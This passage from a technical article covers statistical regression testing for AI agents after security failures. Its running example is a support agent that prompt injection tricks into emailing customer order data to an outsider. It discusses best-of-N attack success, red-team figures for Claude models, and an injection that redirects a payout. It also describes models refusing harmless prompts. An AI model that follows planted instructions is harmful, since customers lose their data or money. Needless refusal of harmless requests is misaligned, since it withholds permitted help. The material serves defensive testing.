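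Thirty runs per deletion would be expensive for an agent. Valle and colleagues' method uses fewer runs by trying each shortened input once and provisionally accepting it if that run fails. It does the 30 runs only when the single run passes or when it rechecks a saved result, and it returns to an earlier version if the failure has become too rare. The shortened inputs often failed more reliably than the originals, apparently because the deleted parts had added randomness. Padding in a prompt might also add randomness, but results from lifts and robots are weak evidence for that.

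A team with a small budget could use three of five during the search and stop each set of five once its result is certain. This averages fewer than four runs per deletion at either rate in the table. The team could then run the final input at least 20 times, alongside the original, and go back to a longer version if the rate has clearly dropped.

### False alarms across a suite

A rule of "no failures anywhere" also becomes impractical when a team has many saved cases. Suppose it has 200 cases, each with a remaining failure rate of 1%, and runs each one five times before a release. About ten of those 1,000 runs will fail even if nothing has changed. The chance of no failures is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000, so in practice the rule blocks every release. The same happens if the agent is perfect but a judging model wrongly flags 1% of clean runs.

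Ordinary software teams already deal with frequent false alarms from flaky tests, whose results vary while the code stays the same. According to *What Made This Test Flake?* (2022), Google uses 2% to 16% of its automated testing resources to rerun such tests. *Debugging Flaky Tests using Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (2023) cites a survey in which developers who met flaky tests more often were also more likely to ignore genuine alarms. Rerunning a flaky test until it passes is especially bad for safety tests, because a test that fails 70% of the time has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three tries.

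A threshold for each case reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a case whose rate has risen. The first column below gives the chance of blocking a release in which all 200 cases still have their old 1% rate. The other two give the chance of catching one case whose rate has risen to 70% and to 20%, respectively.

| Rule for blocking a release | False alarm, whole suite | Catches a 70% rate | Catches a 20% rate |
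|---|---|---|---|
| Any failing run | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 67% |
| Two or more of five in one case | 18% | 97% | 26% |
| Three or more of five in one case | 0.2% | 84% | 6% |
| One failing run triggers 20 more, and three of those fail | 1% | 99.8% | 53% |

The last rule does best overall because it uses extra runs only on doubtful cases. About ten of the 200 cases would need more runs, adding roughly 200 to the original 1,000. The rule still misses nearly half of the cases where the failure returns in 20% of runs, mostly because their first five runs happen to be clean.

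Another option is to compare new results with a stored baseline, the results of an earlier version that the team accepted. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for regression testing of agents, does this with Fisher's test and also requires the change to be large enough to matter. It can return "inconclusive" instead of a verdict for or against the new version, so too few runs do not count as a pass.

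A baseline comparison suits cases with a known and tolerated failure rate, but it is slow to detect rare, serious failures. If a case had no failing runs in 20 under the old version, it needs five in the next 20 before a one-sided Fisher's test shows a regression at the usual 5% level. In the support agent, that would mean dismissing four leaks as possible bad luck. Testing 200 cases at the 5% level can also produce up to ten false alarms on average. Bhardwaj therefore applies the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which ranks the cases by strength of evidence and tests the strongest at 5% divided by the number of cases. With 200 cases that limit is 0.025%, and the same case would need ten failing runs in 20 to meet it if it had the strongest evidence.

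Counting failing runs across the whole suite avoids the correction, but it can miss a single returning vulnerability. If that vulnerability's test fails 70% of the time, it adds only three or four failing runs to the usual ten, and chance alone often moves the total by three.

Stopping early saves runs when the result is clear. Bhardwaj adapts a method from the statistician Abraham Wald, the sequential probability ratio test. The team picks an acceptable rate $p_0$ and an unacceptable one $p_1$, and keeps a running score:

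$$\text{failing run: } + \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} \qquad\qquad \text{clean run: } + \ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

A failing run raises the score because it is more likely at the unacceptable failure rate than at the acceptable one, and a clean run lowers it. Testing stops when the score crosses an upper or a lower limit. The limits depend on how often the team will accept a false alarm or a miss. With 5% for false alarms and 10% for misses, they are 2.89 and −2.25. If the acceptable failure rate is 1% and the unacceptable one is 70%, a failing run adds 4.25 and a clean run subtracts 1.19, so one failing run is enough to signal a regression and two clean runs are enough to accept the case.

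Failure rates that are closer together take many more runs to tell apart. Bhardwaj estimates that a test with a fixed number of runs needs about 109 to distinguish a 10% failure rate from a 20% one. With early stopping, his formulas give an average of about 54 runs whichever rate is true, although his worked example lists 52 and 34. The limits for stopping early have to be set in advance, because a developer who watches the results and stops when they look good will accept too many bad versions. Two clean runs are also weak protection against a vulnerability that has returned at a lower rate than expected. If the failure rate is 20%, two clean runs occur 64% of the time.

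### The attacker's tries

For an attacker, a failing run is a success, and one may be enough. The chance of at least one success in $N$ independent tries is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

If a guardrail fails 1% of the time, an attacker who tries 100 times will get through at least once about 63% of the time. A team that runs the same case five times before release will see a failure only 5% of the time.

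Whether an attacker gets 100 tries depends on the application. In the July 2026 safety report for its model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic points out that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection and that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking. Indirect prompt injection partly avoids these limits. If 1,000 customers upload the same malicious document to the support agent, the attacker gets 1,000 tries for the effort of one, and at a 1% success rate about ten customers would lose their data.

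The formula applies to a single case, and using a suite's average rate in it can give the wrong answer. If 100 cases each fail 1% of the time, about 63 of them will fail at least once in 100 tries each. If one case always fails and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, but only one case will fail. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by estimating how the rates are spread across cases. From 100 tries per harmful request, its method predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 tries with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The paper also reports that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another on the first try but more successful by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single tries can mislead.

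Published figures for AI agents show the same unevenness. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the second figure would be 99%. In the Opus 5 report, Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 computer-use scenarios, and 0.54% of all attempts succeeded. Every success came from the same scenario, which therefore had a rate of about 7.5%. In a later Anthropic report, from September 2026, 9.26% of attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 on coding tasks succeeded, yet in 9 of the 40 scenarios all 200 attempts failed. The team should therefore keep a separate count for each case, since the average may not match the rate for any of them.

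### Correlated runs

These calculations assume independent runs, but real runs often aren't independent. Ten runs in the same minute may use the same model version, the same cached data and the same judging model, which may repeat the same mistake. At temperature zero, a model produces mostly the same output each time, so ten runs may provide little more information than one. Outputs can still vary because of how a provider groups requests on its servers, as *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) notes.

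A standard correction from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the damage. If $n$ runs come from one batch and any two of them have correlation $\rho$, they are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. With no correlation, $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals $n$, and with perfect correlation it is 1. At a correlation of only 0.1, 59 clean runs are worth about nine independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 5% to about 29%. More runs in the same batch barely help, since at this correlation no batch is worth more than ten independent runs. It is better to spread the runs over several days, with new sessions and a freshly reset test environment.

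Related cases cause a similar problem. Five rewordings of one attack may all start working after the same model update, so they don't count as five independent pieces of evidence. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* tested several coding agents on the same tasks, so it compared the totals task by task instead of treating every result as independent. A team can do the same by grouping the cases that came from one finding.

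### Choosing a rule by severity

Zero tolerance makes sense when a single failing run would cause serious or irreversible harm, such as sending customer data to a stranger or moving money. It is practical only for a small number of cases with reliable checks. If the shop has five such cases and runs each 59 times, it needs 295 runs. If each case still has a 1% failure rate, this rule would block the release 95% of the time, which is the right result for a data leak. Any failing run should hold up the release until someone has found the cause, even if a rerun passes.

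Even this standard leaves room for a failure rate of almost 5% in each case, which is far too high if an attacker can try repeatedly. Such cases also need a control in ordinary code, like the permission check on outgoing addresses. The developer Simon Willison (2026), writing about an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attack attempts, sees real progress in models' resistance but still advises against deploying a system in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.05% on the failure rate after 6,000 clean runs of one attack, but it gives no bound for an attack that nobody has tried yet.

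For failures that do limited harm and can be undone, such as revealing part of the system instructions, a threshold with extra runs for doubtful cases is usually enough. Baseline comparison is better suited to frequent, minor problems, such as an agent that sometimes gives advice outside its scope. It also works for benign twins, because a model may occasionally decline a harmless request for no clear reason, and the team mainly needs to know whether a fix has made this more common. If the old agent declined a return form in 2 of 50 runs and the new one declines it in 12 of 50, the probability of so large a rise by chance is under 1% by Fisher's one-sided test, and the developers should look for over-blocking.

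## Experiments on shrinking prompts and agent runs

In 2026, three groups of researchers used delta debugging, or something close to it, to shrink inputs to language models. Zhou and colleagues shrank harmless prompts that models had refused, Alfageeh and colleagues shrank a worked example inside a prompt, and in *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues shrank a coding agent's failed runs. None of them shrank a security finding from a deployed product, so applying their results to the support agent is an extrapolation. The closest security work, *PromptLocate* (2025), looks for injected instructions by running a detector over segments of a document. This does not show which segments are necessary for the failure.

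### How far the inputs shrank

Wrongly refused prompts are convenient to study because the failure being reproduced is a refusal, which harms nobody. Zhou and colleagues took prompts designed to sound dangerous but be harmless from two public collections, OR-Bench and XSTest, and sent them to six models, ranging from the small open model Gemma 3 1B to GPT-5. Their sentence-then-word search sent each shortened prompt to the model at temperature zero, and a small judging model classified each reply as a refusal or not.

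This check was accurate. Three safety experts labelled 400 of the replies in a blind test, and the judging model's verdict differed from their majority verdict on only six. In all six, the model had classified an ordinary reply as a refusal, an error that makes the search accept a bad deletion.

The search also took few model calls, about 11 for an average XSTest prompt and 18 for an average OR-Bench prompt. It used roughly six and nine times as many tokens as the original prompts, which are short, at about 8 and 18 words. For 18 separate words, ddmin needs 378 tests in the worst case and at most 8 if a single word is responsible, so the real searches were much closer to the best case. At a higher temperature, the three-of-five rule would increase 18 calls to about 70.

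Many of the resulting fragments were easy to understand, such as "convincing hoaxes" or "explosive device". Others were leftovers nobody would type, such as "some questionable methods taxes?". These leftovers still show a developer which words the model reacted to, but they are poor test inputs.

Alfageeh and colleagues used ddmin to preserve a correct output instead of a failure. They prompt a model to turn programming requests into logical constraints, and include a worked example of 1,749 characters to show the format. They let ddmin cut this example as long as the model's answers to two test inquiries still matched its answers with the full example. They counted unstable results as unresolved, as described earlier.

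They ran the search on six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, each at two temperatures. It removed 65.3% of the example's characters on average, ranging from 38.4% for Mistral Small to 87.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. It usually kept the labels and logical notation but removed most of the notes on how one request related to the next. Larger models generally needed less of the example, but there were exceptions. The search removed an average of about 68% for Gemma 2, which has 9 billion parameters, and about 44% for Mistral Small, which has 24 billion.

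Agent runs contain much more material to remove. Wang and colleagues used one successful and one failed run of OpenHands, a coding agent, for each of roughly 300 programming tasks based on GitHub issues. They counted every message as a step, including the task description, model turns and tool results.

To test a subset of steps, they started a fresh copy of the project and reran the recorded commands and file edits from those steps in order. The agent then continued live until it stopped, and they ran the task's own tests on the result. They accepted the subset only if exactly the same tests failed as in the full run.

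A language model proposed which steps to keep, so the reduced runs are not guaranteed to be 1-minimal. Most accepted subsets were the model's first suggestion. Of the 298 failed runs, 78.9% had a shorter version that reproduced the failure, and the median run shrank from 129 steps to 8. The team would have to save the full run for the remaining fifth.

The causes may be less compact than the figure of 8 steps suggests. Successful runs shrank even further, from a median of 127 steps to 4, presumably because the agent could solve the task again with little help from the recording. It could also repeat a mistake without help. The tests for a bug that the agent was supposed to fix also fail if it never touches the code. Nearly all the reduced runs kept at least one of the agent's own edits, but that doesn't show the edit caused the failure. The support agent is a clearer case because it can't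 leak anything unless it acts. If a few recorded steps were enough to bring the leak back, they would very likely be part of the cause.

### Whether the remainder explains the failure

Zhou and colleagues warn that a fragment may not be the only cause of a refusal, and their repair experiment shows how much this matters. GPT-4o reworded the fragment within each refused prompt, and a repair counted as successful if the model then answered.

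This worked for 86% of the refused XSTest prompts, averaged across the six models, but for only 52% of the longer OR-Bench prompts. In the other 48%, either something else in the prompt also triggered a refusal or the new wording still sounded alarming. Rewriting the entire prompt repaired 64% of the OR-Bench prompts but moved further from the original meaning. On XSTest it repaired 83%, slightly fewer than the targeted edit.

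Some of the OR-Bench refusals were probably correct. In a separate check, three experts labelled 300 prompts, half of them from the supposedly harmless OR-Bench set. The error rates Zhou and colleagues report imply that the experts judged 56 of those 150 prompts harmful. If a model answers a harmful request after a small change in wording, the change is a jailbreak rather than a repair. A team that collects over-blocked requests as benign twins should therefore have a person confirm that each one is harmless.

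Zhou and colleagues also used the fragments to write new tests. They combined two fragments on a similar topic into a harmless request, for example one about misleading narratives and convincing hoaxes for a magic show. Two models scored each request for harmfulness, and the researchers discarded those that were too harmful or too obviously innocent. Fragments from OR-Bench produced 962 to 1,225 usable prompts per model. The models refused 57% of these on average, compared with 49% of the original OR-Bench prompts. When GPT-4o rewrote whole prompts without being given the fragments, only 141 to 358 per model passed the same filter.

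Using more fragments did not always help. One Qwen model refused 30% of prompts with one fragment, 38% with two and 31% with three. Prompts with three fragments were also more likely to be genuinely harmful, so the filter removed more of them.

The experiment closest to a real product used Aider, an open-source coding assistant, with GPT-5 mini as its model. Aider refused 191 of 482 generated prompts about software engineering, and rewording the fragment fixed 121 of those refusals (63%). This suggests that the method still works when a model is wrapped in other software. However, the prompts were artificial and the failures were all over-blocking, so the experiment is weak evidence about attacks.

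When failures vary more than refusals do, a strict check can keep the search on the original failure. Wang and colleagues describe a 103-step run that failed 14 tests. The model first proposed keeping 8 steps, then 12. Both versions still failed but reproduced only 5 of the 14 failures, so the researchers rejected them. A different set of 12 steps reproduced all 14.

Evidence from ordinary software suggests that this kind of slippage is more common when the search cuts more aggressively. In *Mitigating (and Exploiting) Test Reduction Slippage*, Holmes, Groce and Alipour put pairs of bugs into a small Python program and shrank tests for it. Slightly over 8% of the tests showed slippage. When they shrank tests for Mozilla's JavaScript engine line by line, 3 of 113 showed slippage. In earlier work on the same engine, with a reducer that also cut individual characters and simplified the code,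 the estimated rate was 23%.

Holmes and colleagues also used the original test to look for further bugs. They removed one or more pieces of the reduced test from the original, and if what remained still failed, they shrank it too. In the JavaScript engine, this revealed an average of 1.34 different bugs per test instead of one. For the support agent, this would extend the earlier check on the document without sentences 3 and 6. Any second trigger it reveals should become a separate case.

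Wang and colleagues found that a language model was unreliable at identifying the cause of a failed run from its log. They inserted single faults, such as a corrupted command or a deleted edit, into 297 successful runs and replayed them. The agent often recovered, and only 35.7% of the 3,868 insertions made the run fail. They then gave a model the failed runs and asked it to find the fault.

Across 1,354 of these runs, the model's first guess at the general kind of fault was right 62% of the time, but it named the exact step only 36.9% of the time. Some of these misses were due to strict scoring. When the agent had stopped too early, for example, the model always named the message immediately after the fault. Counting neighbouring steps as correct raises its accuracy on the step to 57.3%. The model did worse on real failures. In 208 failed runs where people had marked the steps that led to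 the failure, its first choice was a marked step 22.6% of the time, compared with 9.7% for a random guess.

An imprecise diagnosis could still be useful. Changing the one step that the model identified as the problem fixed 50.3% of the 298 failed runs, and allowing up to five changes fixed 67.1%. Each repair had to work twice to count. Because the agent ran live after the change, some of these runs might have succeeded on another try without it. For the support agent, a developer who suspects sentence 6 after reading the log should treat this as a guess and test it by deleting the sentence and running the agent several times.

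It is less clear that shorter runs lead to better fixes. Wang and colleagues' larger system uses reduced runs to help one model improve another agent's instructions and tools. In one comparison, the improved agent solved 38.0% of the test tasks when the system had access to diagnoses and reduced runs, and 35.8% when it did not. The researchers ran each version of the improvement process only once, and the difference is within the margin of error.

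### Reduced prompts on other models

A shortened input can be unreliable even on the model that produced it. Alfageeh and colleagues ran each model ten times on its own shortened input. At temperature zero, four of the six models gave the expected answer every time, and at 0.5 only three did. The search had required two matching results for each deletion, but an input that works 80% of the time will pass two tests in a row 64% of the time.

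They then tried each model's shortened example on the other five models, again with ten runs each. This gave 30 pairs, each with one model that shortened the example and another that used it. At temperature zero, 22 pairs produced output in a usable format. These 22 reproduced an average of 78.1% of the expected constraints, and eight reproduced every constraint. At temperature 0.5, 28 pairs produced usable output, with an average accuracy of 75.1%.

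The most heavily cut examples tended to transfer worst. The table shows four of the models at temperature zero.

| Model that shrank the example | Tokens left (approx.) | Other models with usable output | Average accuracy on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29 | 4 of 5 | under 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 63 | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90 | 5 of 5 | 96.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 153 | 5 of 5 | 88.8% |

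Alfageeh and colleagues conclude that aggressive shrinking overfits the prompt to one model. It removes text that this model can do without but others still need. However, shorter examples did not always transfer worse, since Gemma's example transferred better than Mistral's longer one. The researchers studied only one worked example and two inquiries, and they tested no commercial models.

In the most striking comparison, a search using Qwen 2.5 32B shrank the same starting text at two temperatures. At temperature zero, it left about 63 tokens, and no other model could use the result. At 0.5, it left about 97 tokens, and all five other models could use the result, with an average accuracy of 93.4%. A team that shrinks an input only once therefore cannot tell whether the shortened version will work on other models.

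This problem would make a regression case falsely reassuring. Suppose the shop switches to a new model and the two remaining sentences no longer cause a leak. The new model may be safer, or the sentences may have been enough only for the old one. Successive versions from one provider probably have more in common than Llama and Qwen do, but the earlier comparison of models that differed only in their safety data found that this difference can change which attack prompts work.

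For ordinary software, however, Trail of Bits' *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About Test-Case Reduction* (2019) suggests that a reduced test may find bugs in future versions better than the original, because it may be less closely fitted to the current code. That makes sense when the deleted material only exercised unrelated parts of a program. But in a prompt, text that can be deleted without stopping an attack on one model may be what makes the attack work on another. For example, the shop's current model might follow the planted instruction with or without a paragraph about return deadlines, while a more cautious model might follow it only because the paragraph makes the instruction look like part of a normal form.

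### Keeping the original and the reduced input

The team should therefore save both versions. The reduced input suits frequent tests after small changes to the application. The original is also worth running when the model changes and before declaring the problem fixed. The team should measure each version's failure rate separately, on the same model and settings, so that it can tell whether a later difference is new.

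After a model change, the original and reduced inputs may give different results. If either one still fails, the vulnerability is still there. If only the original fails, the reduced input has become a poor test, and the team can shrink the original again on the new model and keep the new reduced version alongside the old one. If only the reduced input fails, a filter may have started to block the original because of something in the padding, which an attacker could leave out.

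A partly shrunk version can also be useful. Alfageeh and colleagues recommend shrinking on a model whose results transfer well, even if another model would allow a shorter prompt. A team that uses only one model can get some of the same benefit by stopping at complete sentences and testing the result on a second model it might adopt later. If the second model leaks data when given the original document but not the reduced one, the shrinking has probably removed too much.

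Fixes can also be specific to one model. Wang and colleagues took ten sets of instructions and tools they had developed for one model's coding agent and tried them with two other models. The average benefit was close to zero. The clearest exception was a set that included an editing tool to prevent errors in how commands handled quotation marks, a problem that was not specific to one model. This suggests that a permission check in the support agent would be more likely to keep working after a model upgrade than an extra sentence in its instructions, although the experiment measured coding performance rather than safety.

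This means keeping the original after the fix is confirmed, so the team has to replace any private details in it too. It should make and test these replacements while the vulnerable version of the application is still available, because if the edited document fails as an attack on the fixed version, the team can't tell whether the fix or the edits stopped it.

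## Experiments on repeating prompts and replaying agent runs

The arithmetic of repeated runs assumes that a case's failure rate is known. Several experiments have measured how much a model's behaviour varies when given the same prompt repeatedly, and some of the variation comes from the servers or the judging model. Agents also use tools and live data, which may return different results each time, so researchers have built systems that record an agent's run and replay parts of it.

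### Sending the same prompt again

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The requests contained no jailbreaks. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A seed is the number that starts the random generator, so a new seed normally gives a new draw. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

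The table shows the percentage of requests that got more than one label.

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

The label changed for 5% to 12% of requests even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). The figures in the last column are higher than the others partly because a label has more chances to change in 20 runs than in five.

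Some of these changes are minor, such as a reply that moves between a refusal and a hedged half-answer, both of which many teams would consider acceptable. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average across the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Counting it as compliance gave 17.8%. A team that defines a forbidden outcome also has to decide how to count partial help, and its measured failure rate will depend on that decision.

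The unstable requests were mostly borderline ones. For 89% of the 112 requests involving copyrighted material, the most common label applied to fewer than 16 of the 20 runs. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were that unstable. Larsen suggests that safety training covers self-harm clearly but doesn't settle whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. Attackers can exploit borderline requests by repeating them. In 454 combinations of model and request, at least one reply complied fully, and for the median combination an attacker would need an average of two tries to get such a reply.

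These percentages are a poor guide to how often a large commercial agent leaks data after a prompt injection, because all four models are small, Larsen gave them no system instructions, and the requests were not attacks. The experiment still shows that a single clean answer can be luck, even when the developer has turned sampling off.

### Noise in the judging model

Larsen also checked how much of the variation came from the judge by looking at requests for which a model gave exactly the same text five times at temperature 0. Any difference between the labels on identical replies must come from the judge. Llama gave identical text for 643 requests, and the judge's labels varied on one of them. Qwen 2.5 did so for 154, and the labels varied on nine, so at least nine of its 81 label changes at temperature 0 came from the judge. The true number may be higher, because this check excludes replies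 that differ by even a comma. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably added to the noise.

Lowering the judge's temperature makes its verdicts more repeatable. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts over 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured the effect on safety verdicts with two small open judging models. At temperature 0, the measured success rate of an attack was the same whether they required one harmful verdict or ten in a row. Raising the judge's temperature to 1 lowered the measured rate by 15 to 54 percentage points.

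A language model judge can give different verdicts on the same input even at temperature 0. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a judge with a fixed version and settings compared each pair of answers ten times, and two runs on the same pair disagreed about 5% of the time. All of the disagreement came from about 13% of the pairs, where two runs disagreed roughly 40% of the time.

The wording of the judge's instructions can also affect its verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) reworded the instructions for two OpenAI judging models without changing the meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of the tested cases. Yagubyan deliberately used pairs of similarly good answers, and choosing between those is harder than checking whether a reply contains a customer's orders.

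A judge that gives repeatable scores can still be inaccurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B repeated its scores exactly 97.3% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 92.3% of the time, yet Llama's scores matched human ratings less well. High agreement between judges can also be misleading. In Larsen's data, a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the replies of two of the models and agreed with Claude on 89.1% of them, but most of that agreement was on plain refusals. Of the 3,453 replies that at least one judge labelled as full compliance, both judges gave that label to only 41%.

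Such errors distort a case's measured failure rate. If a judge misses a share $m$ of failing runs and wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean ones, a true failure rate $p$ will appear as

$$p_{\text{measured}} = p(1-m) + (1-p)f$$

When a judge wrongly flags good runs, it adds to the false alarms discussed earlier. When it misses failures, a clean result becomes weaker evidence. If a judge misses half of all failing runs and never raises a false alarm, 59 clean verdicts rule out only true failure rates above about 10%, compared with 5% for a judge that makes no errors.

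A team can measure the random part of the error by saving the replies and having the judge label each one several times. To find the consistent part, a person has to label a sample by hand. The support agent's case avoids both problems because its check is a program that searches the outgoing mail.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

The replies themselves also varied at temperature 0. Qwen 2.5 produced identical text five times for only 17.6% of Larsen's requests. This happens because a language model adds up very many numbers to score each possible next token, and computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of the additions can affect the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1.

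Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that Horace He wrote for the AI company in September 2025, attributes the differences between repeated runs of a prompt mainly to changes in batch size. A provider's server processes many customers' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software may add numbers in a different order for a different batch size, so the same request can get slightly different scores at quiet and busy times. A common explanation is that the parallel processors in a graphics chip (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order, but the article argues that this is not the main cause, because repeating the same large multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result every time.

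Usually this makes no difference. But if two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny shift can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that added numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in one test with a smaller model.

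Customers of a hosted model can't make that change themselves. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to a commercial service ten times each at temperature 0. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Hardware and batch size can also change a model's results at temperature 0. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at that setting on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups with the usual 16-bit arithmetic, and zero with 32-bit arithmetic. The two models that did not write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on the same contest. A longer output has more places where two tokens are almost equally likely, so this problem probably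 affects agents that write a lot over many steps more than simple chatbots.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities directly. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably between runs, while those close to 0 or 1 shifted much less. A model that is almost certain to refuse a request will therefore probably refuse it regardless of the batch, while a model that is close to undecided may refuse in one run and comply in another. This fits Larsen's finding that instability occurs mostly in borderline requests.

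Temperature 0 also changes what a test measures. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability to a first token that leads to a refusal and 30% to one that leads to a leak. At temperature 0 it refuses practically every time, but at temperature 1 it leaks in 30% of runs. If customers use the model at temperature 1, a suite that runs at temperature 0 will miss the vulnerability. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) recommends deterministic settings for diagnosis, such as checking whether a new prompt template caused a change. To learn how the deployed agent behaves, it recommends looking at the spread of results over many runs.

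### The settings a case must capture

Hydari and Iqbal also trace variation between an agent's runs to the software that assembles the model's input, the code that turns its output into actions, and the tools that respond. A fixed seed controls only the sampling. If a web page, the search results or the agent's memory changes between runs, the second model call is not a repeat of the first. A case therefore needs a record of everything that could have affected the failing run.

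| Setting | What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The most specific version name available, the date, and any version identifier in the response | The same name may now refer to a different model |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, other sampling limits, maximum length, reasoning effort, and the seed if there is one | The test measures a failure rate that customers never experience |
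| System instructions | The full text that the model received | The rerun tests different rules |
| Conversation history | Every earlier turn, including the agent's own | The attack may depend on an earlier message |
| Retrieved documents | The text that reached the model, in the same order | The search no longer returns the planted document |
| Tool definitions and results | Each tool's name, description and permissions, and what each call returned | The order lookup returns nothing, so the agent has nothing to leak |
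| Filter versions | Versions and thresholds of all filters, and of the judging model | A filter update hides the failure, or a new judge raises a false alarm |
| Clock and account state | Date, time zone, and the test account's orders, address and permissions | The return deadline has passed, so the agent declines for an unrelated reason |

Most of these gaps can make a run pass for reasons unrelated to the fix. Before relying on a case, the team should rebuild it from the saved settings and confirm that it still fails on the vulnerable version at about the original rate. A customer of a hosted model cannot record the batch in which a request was processed, so the team should also record the number and dates of the runs used to calculate the original rate.

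### Recording a run and replaying part of it

Tool results and account state are hard to rebuild by hand, so recording them while the agent runs is often easier. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a system that makes such recordings and replays them to test new code. The system works with boundaries, the points where the agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses a route. A rerun can diverge from the original run at these points.

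The developer marks each boundary with a line of code. Whenever the agent crosses one, Chronicle saves an "envelope" with the input, the output, and details such as the model version and sampling settings. It removes secrets before storing anything. Each envelope has a name and a number, so the agent's second model call is always "model 2", however many tool calls came before it.

In a full replay, every boundary returns its saved output. The run needs no model calls and takes the same course each time, which makes it a good test of the ordinary code between the boundaries. But it can't test a fix inside a tool, because the tool never runs.

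Cut-point replay solves this by using recorded responses at some boundaries and running others live with new code. If the shop adds a permission check to the support agent's email tool, a cut-point replay of the leak could look like this.

| Boundary | Recorded run | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Reads the question and the document, and requests the order history | From the record |
| Order lookup 1 | Returns the order history | From the record |
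| Model 2 | Requests an email to the outside address | From the record |
| Email 1 | Sends the email | Live, with the new permission check and a test mailbox |
| Model 3 | Answers the customer | Live |

The test replays recorded model output containing the same dangerous request each time, to check whether the new email tool blocks it. With the old tool, the email reaches the test mailbox and the test fails. The last model call runs live because its recorded answer is based on the email having been sent.

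New code may also pass a boundary more or fewer times than the old code. Chronicle matches the first call with the first saved envelope, the second with the second, and so on. If a new version looks up the orders twice, there is no second envelope, and the replay stops with an error instead of continuing with the wrong data. Someone then has to record the run again. This call-count check doesn't detect when calls change order but their counts stay the same. It also doesn't cover a call the developer forgot to mark, which runs live.

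The call-count check also doesn't cover what each call contains. If the shop's developers add a sentence to the system instructions and replay the recorded model calls, they get the answers the model gave under the old instructions, so they can't use this test to evaluate the new sentence.

### Six failures and 192 mutants

Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six small agents that each call a model, then a tool, then the model again. They call the six recorded failures incidents, but they built the agents themselves and based the failures on known types. In one, the agent is asked to sell about $1,000 of stock and instead sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. In another, an injection changes the account that receives a payout. The others involve a refund based on the order number, an invoice in the wrong currency, an email to too many people and the deletion of a production file.

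For each failure, Chawla and Koul wrote a guarded version of the tool, for example with a cap on the amount. They also wrote a cut-point test, which replays the first model call and runs the rest live. All six tests failed on the unguarded tool, passed on the guarded one, and still passed after harmless edits to the code. For comparison, they used full stubbing, which returns the recorded output at every boundary, as in a full replay. Those tests failed on every version because the stubs always returned the recorded unsafe result. Chawla and Koul acknowledge that they wrote the failures, guards and tests together, so a perfect score shows only that the mechanism works on these examples.

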